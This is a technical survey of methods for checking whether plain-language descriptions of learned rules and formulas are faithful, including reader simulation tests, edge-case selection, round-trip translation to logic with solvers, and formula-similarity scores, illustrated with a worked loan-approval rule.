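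That pass rate only measures whether the text matches the small model's own calculation. In one example, the original model estimated a benefit of 0.2150, and the combination of the student's mathematics score and school climate lowered the estimate by 0.0156. The small model estimated 0.3292, and the same combination raised its estimate by 0.0731. The small model's contributions still added up correctly, and its text matched them. A checker for rules must therefore take its list from the original formula, not from a generator's restatement of it.

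The table shows how the checks in these studies would apply to rules:

| Check | Use for a rule |
|---|---|
| Membership | Finds invented conditions |
| Coverage | Finds omissions, if it covers every condition and not just the most important |
| Direction | Becomes a check of comparison signs |
| Values | Becomes a check of thresholds |
| Recommendation | Becomes a check of the conclusion |
| Adding up | Applies only to figures such as "3 of 5, or 60%" |
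| Kind of evidence | Has no clear equivalent |

Coverage matters more for rules than for these explanations, which can reasonably leave out minor factors. It also needs its own score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calculate accuracy only for features that appear in the text, so leaving one out doesn't lower the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the same kind of accuracy but reports coverage separately.

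### Repair after a failed check

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) repairs SHAP explanations over several rounds. In each round, a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, code compares them with the table, and the generator receives a description of the errors, such as which feature has the wrong sign. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%. VERITYGATE gained much less from its single round, and a second round brought Sonnet no clear improvement. But most of VERITYGATE's failures concerned the choice of evidence, so the two results are not directly comparable.

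In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) gave the whole check to a second language model, which either accepted a text or returned it with reasons. The best verifier rejected 182 of 209 faulty explanations according to the paper's results table, but 164 according to its text. A weaker verifier rejected only 9 of the same 209.

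In a separate test of repair, three of the four pairs of models each reached an accepted text in 63 of 65 faulty cases within ten rounds, and the fourth did so in 64. Acceptance does not prove that the text was correct, and repeated attempts give a faulty text more chances to get through. A verifier that misses 27 of 209 faulty texts (about 13%) would accept at least one of ten faulty versions 75% of the time, if its misses were independent. It is safer to allow two or three rounds and then use a template if none of the texts has been accepted.

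### Right elements, wrong rule

Even with a perfect extractor, the check would accept this description: "The lender refuses applicants with an income below 30,000 and at least two late payments, or an account under a year old." The conditions, thresholds, comparison signs and conclusion are all correct. But the natural reading is (I and L) or A, under which the lender would wrongly refuse high earners with new accounts.

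Joining three conditions with AND and OR, using each condition once, gives eight different rules. One uses only AND, one uses only OR, and six use both. All eight produce the same list, so the check can't distinguish the loan rule from the other seven. The check finds missing or invented conditions and changed thresholds. It can also find a reversed rule if the extractor records which item is the conclusion, but it can't find wrong grouping or a wrong order of "for all" and "there is".

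Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured a similar weakness in checks of stories. They took true summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events to suggest false causes, without changing the events. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one, scored 50.45% at telling the true versions from the misleading ones, where 50% is chance. The same language model scored 64.23% when it judged each text as a whole. Text describing a rule can likewise be wrong even when each condition is right, if the conditions are grouped incorrectly.

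The check is much stronger for a path through a decision tree, where AND joins all the conditions, so their grouping doesn't matter. A program can compare the lists and send any description containing "or", "unless" or "only if" to a person. Horn rules also use only AND, but the order of the variables in each relation matters. "If m is the mother of c and m is married to f, then c is the father of f" has the same relations and letters as the correct rule, but makes the child the father. The list must record each variable's position in each relation, which is harder to extract when the description replaces the letters with "her husband" and "their child".

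## Testing whether a reader can apply the rule from its description

A checklist of conditions can't reveal that a description groups them wrongly, but the decisions people make from the description can. If someone who has read only the description refuses an applicant whom the rule would not refuse, either the description is wrong or the reader has misunderstood it. A test based on this idea has four steps:

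1. Choose some cases and run the rule on each one to get the true output.
2. Hide the rule and give a person or language model only the description.
3. Show the reader one case at a time and ask for the rule's output.
4. Compare the answers with the true outputs.

For the loan rule, a case might be an applicant who earns 45,000, has no late payments and opened the account six months ago. The question should be "Does this rule require a refusal?" and not "Is the loan approved?", because the lender may have other rules.

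Readers should also be able to answer "can't tell". *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to identify an iris from an explanation alone and requires it to name one of two species even if it can't predict which. Forced guesses between two options are right about half the time, so an unclear description would get credit for lucky guesses.

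Tests of rules with variables need small sets of invented facts instead of applicants. For the mined rule about mothers and husbands, the facts could be that Mira is the mother of Col and is married to Fen. A reader will conclude that Fen is Col's father if the description is correct, or that Col is Fen's father if it swaps father and child. The names should be invented because a model's training data may include facts about a real family. If a rule holds only some of the time, the test also needs a question about frequency, such as how many of 100 people with a recorded workplace have a recorded home in the same city.

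### How a wrong reading agrees on 93% of cases

Suppose that 30% of applicants have a low income (I), 20% have at least two late payments (L) and 10% have an account under a year old (A), and that these conditions are independent. The table compares the rule, I and (L or A), with (I and L) or A, which a reader could wrongly take from a description without brackets.

| Conditions that hold | Share of applicants | Rule | Wrong reading |
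|---|---|---|---|
| I, L and A | 0.6% | refuse | refuse |
| I and L | 5.4% | refuse | refuse |
| I and A | 2.4% | refuse | refuse |
| I only | 21.6% | – | – |
| L and A | 1.4% | – | refuse |
| L only | 12.6% | – | – |
| A only | 5.6% | – | refuse |
| none | 50.4% | – | – |

The rule refuses 8.4% of applicants and the wrong reading refuses 15.4%. Only about 55% of the wrong reading's refusals are correct (8.4/15.4). The wrong reading still agrees with the rule on 93% of applicants, because most applicants are refused under neither. A reader who ignored the description and never refused anyone would agree on 91.6%.

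Random test cases can miss the error. Each has a 7% chance of exposing it, so there is an 11% chance that thirty cases all miss it (0.93³⁰), and it takes 42 cases to bring that chance below 5%. A single test applicant with an adequate income and a new account exposes it.

Drawing half the cases from applicants whom the rule refuses would solve only part of the problem. A reader who never refuses anyone would then score 50%, but the wrong reading's score would rise to 96%, because it is right about all of these applicants and the sample would contain more of them.

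It is more informative to report both the share of the reader's refusals that are correct and the share of the rule's refusals that the reader also makes. For the wrong reading, these are 55% and 100%. If the description left out the account condition, they would be 100% and 71%, although overall agreement would be 97.6%.

### Choosing cases

A tester can use all eight combinations of three conditions, but ten conditions have 1,024. When testing every combination is impractical, NASA's software engineering handbook recommends a smaller set of cases that shows each condition independently affecting the outcome. One way is to find, for each condition, two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outputs.

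Testing L in the loan rule requires an applicant with a low income, since late payments make no difference otherwise, and an account at least a year old, since a newer one would lead to a refusal anyway. The two cases are therefore "I only" and "I and L". By the same reasoning, the cases for A are "I only" and "I and A".

To test the income condition, the tester can take any refused applicant and raise the income. Starting from "I and L" gives "L only", which is not refused under either reading, so the resulting set of four cases tests each condition separately but misses the grouping error. Starting from "I and A" gives "A only", which exposes that error but not the misreading "L or (I and A)".

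Cases at the edge of the rule are more reliable. These are refused applicants who would not be refused if any one of their conditions stopped holding, and other applicants who would be refused if any one of their missing conditions held. The loan rule has four:

| Case | Rule | Change that reverses the output |
|---|---|---|
| I and L | refuse | removing either condition |
| I and A | refuse | removing either condition |
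| I only | – | adding L or A |
| L and A | – | adding I |

If a description joins these three conditions using only AND and OR, these four cases are enough to show whether it matches the rule, because meeting an additional condition can never cancel a refusal. A reader who refuses "I and L" must also refuse an applicant who meets all three conditions. A reader who does not refuse "L and A" cannot refuse "L only", "A only" or "none" either. The four answers therefore determine the other four, as long as the reader applies the description consistently.

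The reduction in cases is larger for a path through a decision tree. A path with eight conditions joined by AND needs nine cases instead of 256. One case meets every condition, and the other eight each fail a different one.

Descriptions that contain "not" or an exclusive "or" need more cases. For example, a reader who thinks that either late payments or a new account leads to refusal, but not both together, would get all four edge cases right. Testing an applicant with all three conditions would reveal this mistake. To catch conditions that the reader has invented, the tester should also vary features that the rule doesn't use, such as whether the applicant rents or owns a home.

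To test a threshold, the tester needs cases on either side of the cutoff, with the other conditions set so that the threshold decides the outcome. For "at least two late payments", the tester can use two applicants with low incomes and old accounts, one with one late payment and the other with two. If the reader refuses only the second, the reader has the right cutoff. If the accounts were new, both applicants would be refused regardless of their late payments, so the test would not show which cutoff the reader used. For the income threshold, the tester can use incomes of 29,999 and 30,000, with two late payments in each case.

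A score on chosen cases doesn't estimate how often a reader will be right in practice. The wrong reading fails on two of the eight combinations, or 25%, but on only 7% of applicants. The tester can calculate the second figure by weighting each combination by its share of applicants.

### Tests with people

Even people who know logic often misunderstand sentences translated from formulas. In the LoLa study's comprehension test, Calò and colleagues asked 21 participants 42 questions each about whether one sentence followed from another. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or, for unclear or ambiguous sentences, "other", which the researchers always counted as wrong.

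Participants answered 70.4% of the questions correctly on average. They scored 16.6 percentage points higher on LoLa's sentences than on nearly literal translations, but not significantly higher than on sentences from Ranta's grammar. Agreement between participants was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18), so one person's answer does not reliably predict how others will understand the same sentence.

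At least one of the questions could not have exposed a misreading. It asked whether "only c is a cube" followed from the literal sentence about b and c that has three possible readings. None of them implies this, so "no" was correct whichever reading a participant chose. Asking whether "c is a cube" followed would have separated the correct reading from the other two.

Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, built a quiz from the thresholds in a decision tree. Suppose a flower has a petal width of 0.9 cm, and its path through the tree requires a width between 0.8 and 1.75 cm. One question would be whether a width of 0.5 cm would have led to the same outcome. A program can generate such questions for any tree without a reference text.

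One test used a decision tree that classifies network traffic as harmless or a threat. Ten people with backgrounds in machine learning or security read explanations of ten of the tree's decisions and answered true-or-false questions. They scored an average of 17.3 out of 25 with explanations written by GPT-4 and 12.4 with explanations from a template. The second score is about what they would have got by guessing.

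The wording may not be the only cause of the difference, because GPT-4's prompt contained the whole tree, while the template described only the path taken. Even with a perfect description of one path, a reader can't predict the decision for a case that leaves it, because the case may reach a leaf with the same answer or a different one. Quiz questions about a single rule should therefore be about whether that rule still applies, not whether the model's final decision would change.

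People's ratings of their own understanding are not a good substitute for a quiz. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, explained a refused credit application using LIME, a method that estimates how much each input influenced a prediction. Sixteen people saw LIME's numbers in a table, and 23 others read a text based on the same numbers. The text group rated their understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63.

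The text group did better than the table group at judging whether the decision had been close, but worse at identifying the factors that had counted in the applicant's favour (64% correct against 90%). The text listed those factors in its last sentence, as "minor influences", while the table gave each one its own row and a positive number. The study covered only one decision, so another text might have produced a different result.

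A diagram can also work better than prose. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted the decisions of a program following a learned policy. Those who saw the policy as a tree answered about one more question correctly than those who read either of two text versions. A description for a loan officer could therefore include a small tree or table alongside the sentence.

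### Tests with language models as readers

Language models can answer thousands of test questions cheaply. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) used them to test descriptions of how two classifiers differ. One language model received examples of both classifiers' inputs and outputs and described the differences. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then received the description, new inputs and the first classifier's outputs, and predicted the second classifier's outputs. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction and averaged the results.

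For pairs of decision trees, Doda and colleagues tried adding the structure of both trees to the first model's prompt. The table shows the reader's accuracy with descriptions by GPT-4o. It also includes an estimate of the score from copying the other tree's outputs, based on the accuracies they report for cases where the trees agreed and disagreed.

| Dataset | Copying | Description from examples | Description from examples and structure |
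|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | about 78% | 77% | 88% |
| Diabetes | about 68% | 82% | 91% |
| Car ratings | about 78% | 73% | 85% |

Without the structure, the descriptions gave no clear advantage over copying on two of the three datasets, but with it the reader beat copying on all three. On cases where the trees disagreed, which copying always gets wrong, the reader's accuracy rose from 52–63% to 70–77%.

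Adding internal details helped much less for logistic regression and small neural networks than for decision trees. A tree's structure is already a set of explicit rules, while weights are harder to turn into a simple account of a model's decisions. When the rule is available, it therefore makes sense to give it to the generator along with examples of its output.

An earlier benchmark, ArticulateRules, tested whether language models could state simple rules they learned from examples, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*). On the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 7%. After further training, GPT-3 could apply ten rules with over 90% accuracy, but it did not state the rule correctly in any of 200 attempts.

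These models are now old, but the benchmark's way of choosing test cases is still useful. Ordinary examples couldn't show whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" depended on capital letters, so the researchers added altered inputs containing "DOG". They also point out that even a perfect score can't rule out a slightly different rule, such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", if no test case contains the made-up word. The edge cases for the loan rule avoid this problem only under the assumption that the description uses the same three conditions as the rule.

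Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, checked stated rules without asking a reader to apply them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points on a plane and asked it to classify other points and explain its rule. The researchers then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied. They did this for twenty patterns, including circles, spirals and checkerboards:

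| Result | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| Predictions and stated rule both matched the pattern | 6 |
| Predictions largely matched, but the stated rule did not | 4 |
| Neither matched | 10 |

The stated rule was therefore wrong about the pattern in 14 of 20 cases. In ten of those, the model's predictions were wrong too, so the rule may still have matched the predictions. The clearest mismatches are the other four, where the model classified the pattern well but explained it badly.

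Drawing the boundary is a good way to check descriptions of rules with two numerical conditions, since a shifted threshold or a missing region is immediately visible. However, someone first has to turn the description into a rule that a program can run, which could introduce or hide an error.

### What readers can do without the description

A reader may answer correctly because of what they already know. Most people would guess that a luxury resort is expensive, so their answers reveal little about a description of that rule. To measure this effect, the tester gives the same cases to readers who have not seen the description. If the readers are people, the tester should use a separate group or test the same group before they see the description, because they can't forget it afterward at will.

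*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) shows why this control matters. The paper studies methods that use one language model to describe the activations of another, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Existing benchmarks test these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave a model the original text and the question, but not the activations.

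| Model | Text only | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

On average, neither method did better than a model that had only the text, so a high score on these benchmarks is not evidence that a method reveals anything about the other model's internal workings.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when language models predicted a text classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on half the test cases and wrong on the other half, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% with only a task description and the class names, so they evidently made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly.

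Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" removed this advantage, but the best-scoring explanations then just revealed which class each label stood for, without explaining how the classifier worked. A rule description that includes a worked example could similarly reveal an answer, so the tester should not use that example as a test case.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the control to calculate how much of the possible improvement an explanation provides:

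gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that it misleads readers. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. Five other models used each explanation to predict the answer to a question that differed from the original in at most two features. The gain was between 11% and 37%, but about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong answer.

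For the loan rule, suppose that readers without a description never refuse anyone. On random applicants, the wrong reading then has a gain of only 17%:

(0.930 − 0.916) / (1 − 0.916) = 0.17

On a sample with equal numbers of refused and other applicants, the same wrong reading has a gain of 92%. The formula corrects for what readers can do without the description, but not for badly chosen cases.

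The gain from an explanation also depends on the type of question and the reader's ability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several ways of altering a question and two model readers of different strength. Explanations raised the weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger reader was already more accurate without them.

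Strong readers can do worse with an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five reader models predicted the answers of two Qwen models. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. A tester should therefore use several readers and report each one's results separately.

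Two more controls are useful for rules. In one, some readers get a description of an altered rule, such as one that refuses applicants who earn more than 30,000. If they still refuse low earners, they are relying on general knowledge rather than the text. In the other, readers who understand the notation get the formula itself. If they score 75% with the formula and 74% with the description, better wording is unlikely to help much, and the problem is probably in the questions, the readers or the complexity of the rule.

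## Translating the description back into logic

A test reader judges one case at a time, so a wrong description can go unnoticed if nobody chooses the case that exposes it. A solver can search every possible case at once, but it needs a formula for the description as well as for the rule. The round trip supplies one by translating the description back into logic:

1. A generator turns the rule R into a description.
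2. A separate translator, which sees the description but not R, turns it into a formula R′.
3. A solver searches for a case in which R and R′ give different results.

If the solver proves that no such case exists, R and R′ are logically equivalent. If it finds one, a person can examine the counterexample.

### The loan rule there and back

With its numbers written out, the loan rule R is:

income < 30,000 ∧ (late payments ≥ 2 ∨ account age < 12 months) ⇒ deny

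Suppose the generator writes "Deny the loan if income is below 30,000 and there are at least two late payments or the account is under a year old." The translator groups the first two conditions and returns this R′:

(income < 30,000 ∧ late payments ≥ 2) ∨ account age < 12 months ⇒ deny

The solver looks for values that make ¬(R ↔ R′) true, which happens when one formula is true and the other false. It might return an applicant who earns 45,000, has no late payments and opened the account six months ago. R′ requires a denial for this applicant and R does not.

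Some solvers, such as Z3, can handle arithmetic, so they can also check thresholds. If the description said "more than two late payments", Z3 could return, as a counterexample, an applicant with a low income, an old account and exactly two late payments. The input must also specify what kind of number each quantity is. If late payments aren't declared as whole numbers, Z3 can treat "more than one" and "at least two" as different and return an applicant with 1.5 late payments.

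If the generator writes in a controlled language, a parser can translate the description back into logic exactly. With free text, the translator is usually a language model, which can make its own mistakes.

### Accuracy on generated formulas

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, tested language models on round trips from formula to description and back. Each trip started from a known formula, as a rule description does. The same model did both translations, but the researchers cleared its context in between, so it had only its own description to work from when it wrote the second formula. They told the model not to copy the formula into the description and used a script to check for copying.

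A program generated about 85,000 expressions of increasing length. They included propositional formulas with up to 40 connectives, first-order formulas with up to 37 connectives and quantifiers, and regular expressions, which are patterns for matching strings. Another set used 3-CNF, a restricted form of propositional logic in which a formula is a list of clauses joined by AND, and each clause joins three atoms or negated atoms by OR.

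Accuracy fell as the expressions grew. None of the 17 models exceeded 50% accuracy on logical formulas with more than 20 operators, except on 3-CNF formulas. On those, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect even at the longest lengths, up to 59 operators. The researchers had tuned their prompts on 3-CNF, which helped somewhat, but the contrast still suggests that nesting reduced accuracy more than length did.

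A round trip succeeds only if both translations are right, or if the second happens to undo an error in the first. Ignoring the latter cases, a model that gets each translation right 71% of the time completes only about half of its round trips (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The results therefore understate how well the models described formulas. The loan rule has only two connectives in its body, and a tree path with eight conditions has seven, all AND. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues' results for Lean suggest that newer ones translate far better.

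The errors in this table come from Karia and colleagues, with simpler letters:

| Formula | Description | Translation back | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬P ∧ ¬Q | P and Q are not both true | ¬(P ∧ Q) | Wrong description |
| ¬P ∧ ¬Q | P is not true, and Q is not true either | ¬P ∨ ¬Q | Wrong translation back |
| ¬P ∧ (¬Q ∨ S) | It is not the case that P is true and either Q is false or S is true | ¬(P ∧ (¬Q ∨ S)) | Ambiguous description |
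| ¬P ∧ Q ∧ ¬S | The first is false, the second true and the third false | The same structure with different letters | Missing names |

The solver reports a difference in all four cases, although the second description is correct.

### Round trips that start from English

Lawyers and programmers often have the opposite problem of turning an English rule into a formula. Amrollahi and colleagues tested round-trip translation on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. They had no correct formulas to start from, so a model turned each rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 then compared the two formulas.

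If they differed, a language model diagnosed which translation had failed first. The system repaired that step, redid the later ones and compared again, for up to three rounds. The table shows how many rules ended with equivalent formulas:

| Rules and translator | No repair | Redo all three steps | Repair the diagnosed step | Same repair, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
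| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 86% | 79% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which step had gone wrong. It placed the fault in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, so its repairs amounted to starting again. This was partly because the prompt told it to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 chose the first step much less often.

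Equivalent formulas don't guarantee that either one matches the law. The researchers also used a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It labeled the original law and its back-translation as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules whose formulas were equivalent, and for 29% of the others. This model is unreliable on legal text, so 16% is not an error rate. In a small check of Claude's formulas, one of the researchers judged 13 of the 14 that had passed the round trip to be faithful and found only a minor fault in the remaining one.

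The same person also judged 8 of the 11 formulas that failed the round trip to be faithful. In those cases, the first translation was right and the mismatch arose later. A failed round trip is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but weak evidence that the first formula is wrong.

Twenty-six rules resisted every repair method for at least one of the models. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties:

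- The fixed vocabulary lacked a concept that the law needed, and the two translations chose different substitutes.
- The conditions mixed AND and OR, and the translations grouped them differently.
- An exception became a positive statement in English, and the next translation then reversed its meaning.
- A numerical limit depended on something else, and a translation dropped the dependence. An income limit of 30,000 for single applicants and 45,000 for couples would have this form.

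All four errors can occur with a description of a learned rule. The second and third are the ones that a list of conditions can't detect.

### What changes when the rule is known

If the first translation of a Texas law drops a condition, the English back-translation can describe the shortened formula correctly and the final translation can reproduce it. The two formulas then match, but both are wrong. This can't happen when the process starts from a known rule. If the description omits the income condition, R′ will lack it too unless the translator puts it back, and the solver will find a high-income applicant for whom the two rules give different results.

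*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gives a mathematical example of the same difference. The reference formula for a competition problem about logarithms restricts its variables to whole numbers. The English version says only that three of them exceed 1 and that the fourth is positive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the English into a formula about real numbers, described that formula in English, and then translated the description into a second formula, also about real numbers. The two generated formulas expressed the same claim, but neither matched the reference.

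The real-number version is the stronger claim because it covers every whole number and many other numbers, although Wu and colleagues call it weaker. If the round-trip translation had started from the reference formula, comparing the result with that formula would have exposed the change.

However, a round trip from a known rule tests only the description, not whether the rule itself is right. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compared methods for checking formulas against English sentences, including a round trip. On one benchmark, the round trip accepted 78% of the formulas that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. It translated each formula into English and back without using the original sentence, so a wrong formula passed whenever the model described it correctly. Such a formula should pass when the aim is to check the description.

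A mismatch is also simpler to fix when the rule is known. The system can rewrite the description or translate it again, but it should never change R to make the formulas agree.

### False passes

A false pass occurs when the description is wrong but R′ is equivalent to R. Karia and colleagues estimate its probability as:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × h

Here p₁ is the chance that the description is right, p₂ is the chance that the translation back is right, and h is the chance that the second error exactly undoes the first. If p₁ and p₂ are both 90% and h is 10%, a wrong description passes the check in one of every thousand round trips.

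The multiplication is valid only if the two errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same model does both translations. Suppose a rule joins its conditions with an exclusive "or", and the generator writes "either at least two late payments or a new account". If the translator also treats "either … or" as exclusive, it will recover the rule perfectly. But a loan officer may well read the phrase as inclusive and refuse an applicant who meets both conditions, even though the rule doesn't cover that case.

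A generator might describe "above 1,500 and at most 1,800 days" as "between 1,500 and 1,800 days". A translator that uses the same convention for "between" will restore both comparison signs, although the wording is ambiguous about which endpoints are included.

The translator's instructions can also cause false passes. Translators usually need a list of permitted predicates so that R and R′ use the same names. If the list contains only income, late payments, account age and denial, a model may use all of them and so restore a condition that the description left out. It also couldn't express a condition that the description invented, such as one about home ownership. A safer list covers the whole rule base, like the one for the Texas laws, which had nearly 200 predicates.

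A translator from a different model family should share fewer of the generator's tendencies. But its translation still can't show how a customer or loan officer will understand the text, so translating the text back into logic doesn't replace testing it with readers.

### False alarms

In a false alarm, the description is right but R′ differs from R. The translator may have made a mistake, as in the second row of the table of errors. Weak translators can make the test almost useless. In one of Clark and Katz's tests, where each sentence had seven to ten predicates, three small models voted on the result of the round trip and accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas.

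Differences in vocabulary cause other false alarms. For the mined rule about mothers and husbands, the description might read "a man who is married to the child's mother". A translator could write this as marriedTo(f, m), while the rule has marriedTo(m, f). The solver treats these as different facts unless it has a background rule that marriage goes both ways. It also needs background rules that a year is twelve months and that "refuse" and "deny" stand for the same decision.

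A counterexample can help find the faulty step. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use one to choose between two possible formulas for a programmer's instruction. Their system finds a case where the formulas give different results, and the programmer picks the intended result. In one example, the case was an attempt to insert an empty value into a list. In their experiments, a program that had the correct formula made this choice in place of a programmer.

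For a loan description, the person should see only the text and the counterexample, such as an applicant who earns 45,000, has no late payments and opened the account six months ago. If the person says the text requires a refusal, the description is wrong or at least open to misreading. If not, the translator probably made the mistake. Judging this one case is much quicker than checking the whole description against the formula, and the two formulas are certain to differ on it.

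### Deriving the readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, interprets the sentence with a large hand-written grammar of English rather than a language model. The grammar can return several analyses, and each may leave the order of "every" and "some" open. One program lists the possible orders, and another turns each resulting reading into a formula. Z3 then compares each of these formulas with the formula under test.

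FOL-Proof certifies the formula if at least one reading is equivalent to it. It rejects the formula only if the search was complete and no reading it could convert was equivalent. In most other cases it abstains, for example when the sentence contains a construction it can't convert or the solver runs out of time.

To check a rule description, a developer could give FOL-Proof the description as the sentence and R as the formula, so no translator would have to produce R′. FOL-Proof made the right decision on every one of 2,000 sentence-formula pairs from its own benchmarks. Half of the pairs contained one deliberate error. The best language-model judge, a small Qwen model, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones.

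FOL-Proof abstained on about 22% of the correct formulas in one of these benchmarks, even though their English is fairly regular. When the researchers used it to screen whole reasoning problems, every answer that passed was correct. But only a quarter of the problems in that same benchmark passed, because a single uncertified sentence blocked the whole problem.

Its logic has no functions or equality, so a condition such as "income below 30,000" would have to be a single named predicate, and the number would need a separate check. It also doesn't generally recognise synonyms, so it would not match "refuse" with a predicate called Deny without further preparation.

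Accepting a formula because it matches one reading of a sentence is too lenient for descriptions. FOL-Proof would certify a formula for either reading of "everyone loves someone", although a reader might choose the wrong one. It also accepted "no A is P" as a reading of "some A is not P", which the grammar permits but people would rarely intend. It accepted ten such readings among 3,000 model-written translations of the sentences in the 2,000-pair benchmark.

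A checker for descriptions could use the same list of readings more strictly, passing a description only if every reading matched the rule and showing a person any that didn't. This would flag some sentences for meanings that no reader would consider, but the person could dismiss those quickly.

### Measuring how far two formulas differ

A solver gives only a yes-or-no result, so a formula with one wrong sign gets the same result as an unrelated formula. Developers comparing two generators may need a score that measures how close each formula is to the original rule.

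Suo and Emami (2026) present a method called SIV, which tests a translated formula with a set of short questions. A program derives statements from the reference formula that a correct translation must imply, and others that it must not imply. A theorem prover then checks each one. Applied to the loan rule, such a quiz might look like this:

| Statement | Should it follow? | Does it follow from the wrong grouping? |
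|---|---|---|
| Low income and late payments ⇒ deny | yes | yes |
| Low income and a new account ⇒ deny | yes | yes |
| Low income ⇒ deny | no | no |
| Late payments ⇒ deny | no | no |
| A new account ⇒ deny | no | yes |

The last answer shows that R′ wrongly treats a new account as sufficient by itself. SIV combines the answers into an F1 score, which is 0.80 here. If a description left out the new-account condition, R′ would fail the second question instead.

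The questions about what must not follow are essential. Suo and Emami give the example of changing "every holding company holds some company" to "every holding company holds every company". The stronger claim passes both questions about what must follow, but it also implies two of the four statements it should not imply, which lowers its score to 0.67. The same translation scores 0.76 on BLEU and 0.87 on BERTScore.

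In a controlled test, the severity of an error explained 80% of the variation in SIV's scores, compared with at most 17% for any earlier measure. On 434 real translations that experts had checked, correct translations averaged 0.80 and those with major errors averaged 0.20. Since even correct translations averaged less than 1, a score below 1 doesn't prove that a translation is wrong.

*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) compares formulas without a prover. It turns each formula into a graph of its predicates, variables, quantifiers and connectives. Five of its six scores measure similarity, such as whether the quantifiers govern the same parts and how many edits would turn one graph into the other. The remaining score tests equivalence by rewriting both formulas into a standard form, using laws such as De Morgan's, and checking whether the results are identical.

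This is fast, but the equivalence score can detect only equivalences covered by its rewriting laws. The laws named in the paper don't include the one that turns I ∧ (L ∨ A) into (I ∧ L) ∨ (I ∧ A), so two correct versions of the loan rule could count as different.

A more serious problem is that the published formula for scoring predicates and their arguments ignores argument order. Siddiqi lists swapped arguments among the errors this score detects, but the formula only counts how many arguments two predicates share. Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Alice) share both, so they receive the maximum score. Before using this score for family rules, a developer should test it on a few rules with swapped arguments.

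Both methods compare formulas, so a translator must first turn a free-English description into a formula. A mistake by the translator can cause a low score or a counterexample.

### When equivalence accepts too much

Logical equivalence can be too easy to prove in mathematics. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Both are theorems, so a prover with Lean's mathematical library can derive each from the other by proving it directly and ignoring the assumption. By that standard, any theorem would count as a correct translation of any other.

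SemantEq therefore limits how a proof may turn one statement into the other. The proof can rearrange the logic, replace an expression using an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in certain ways, such as dropping one part of an AND. Steps like these must lead from each statement to the other. A weakening usually can't be undone, so requiring both directions prevents a translation from passing merely because it claims less.

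On one benchmark, the SemantEq search found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and never accepted a non-equivalent one. A language model can find more proofs, but under two of four prompts it also claimed to prove both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs. When Li and colleagues checked the model's proofs against the permitted steps, up to 81% of the equivalent pairs passed and none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs did.

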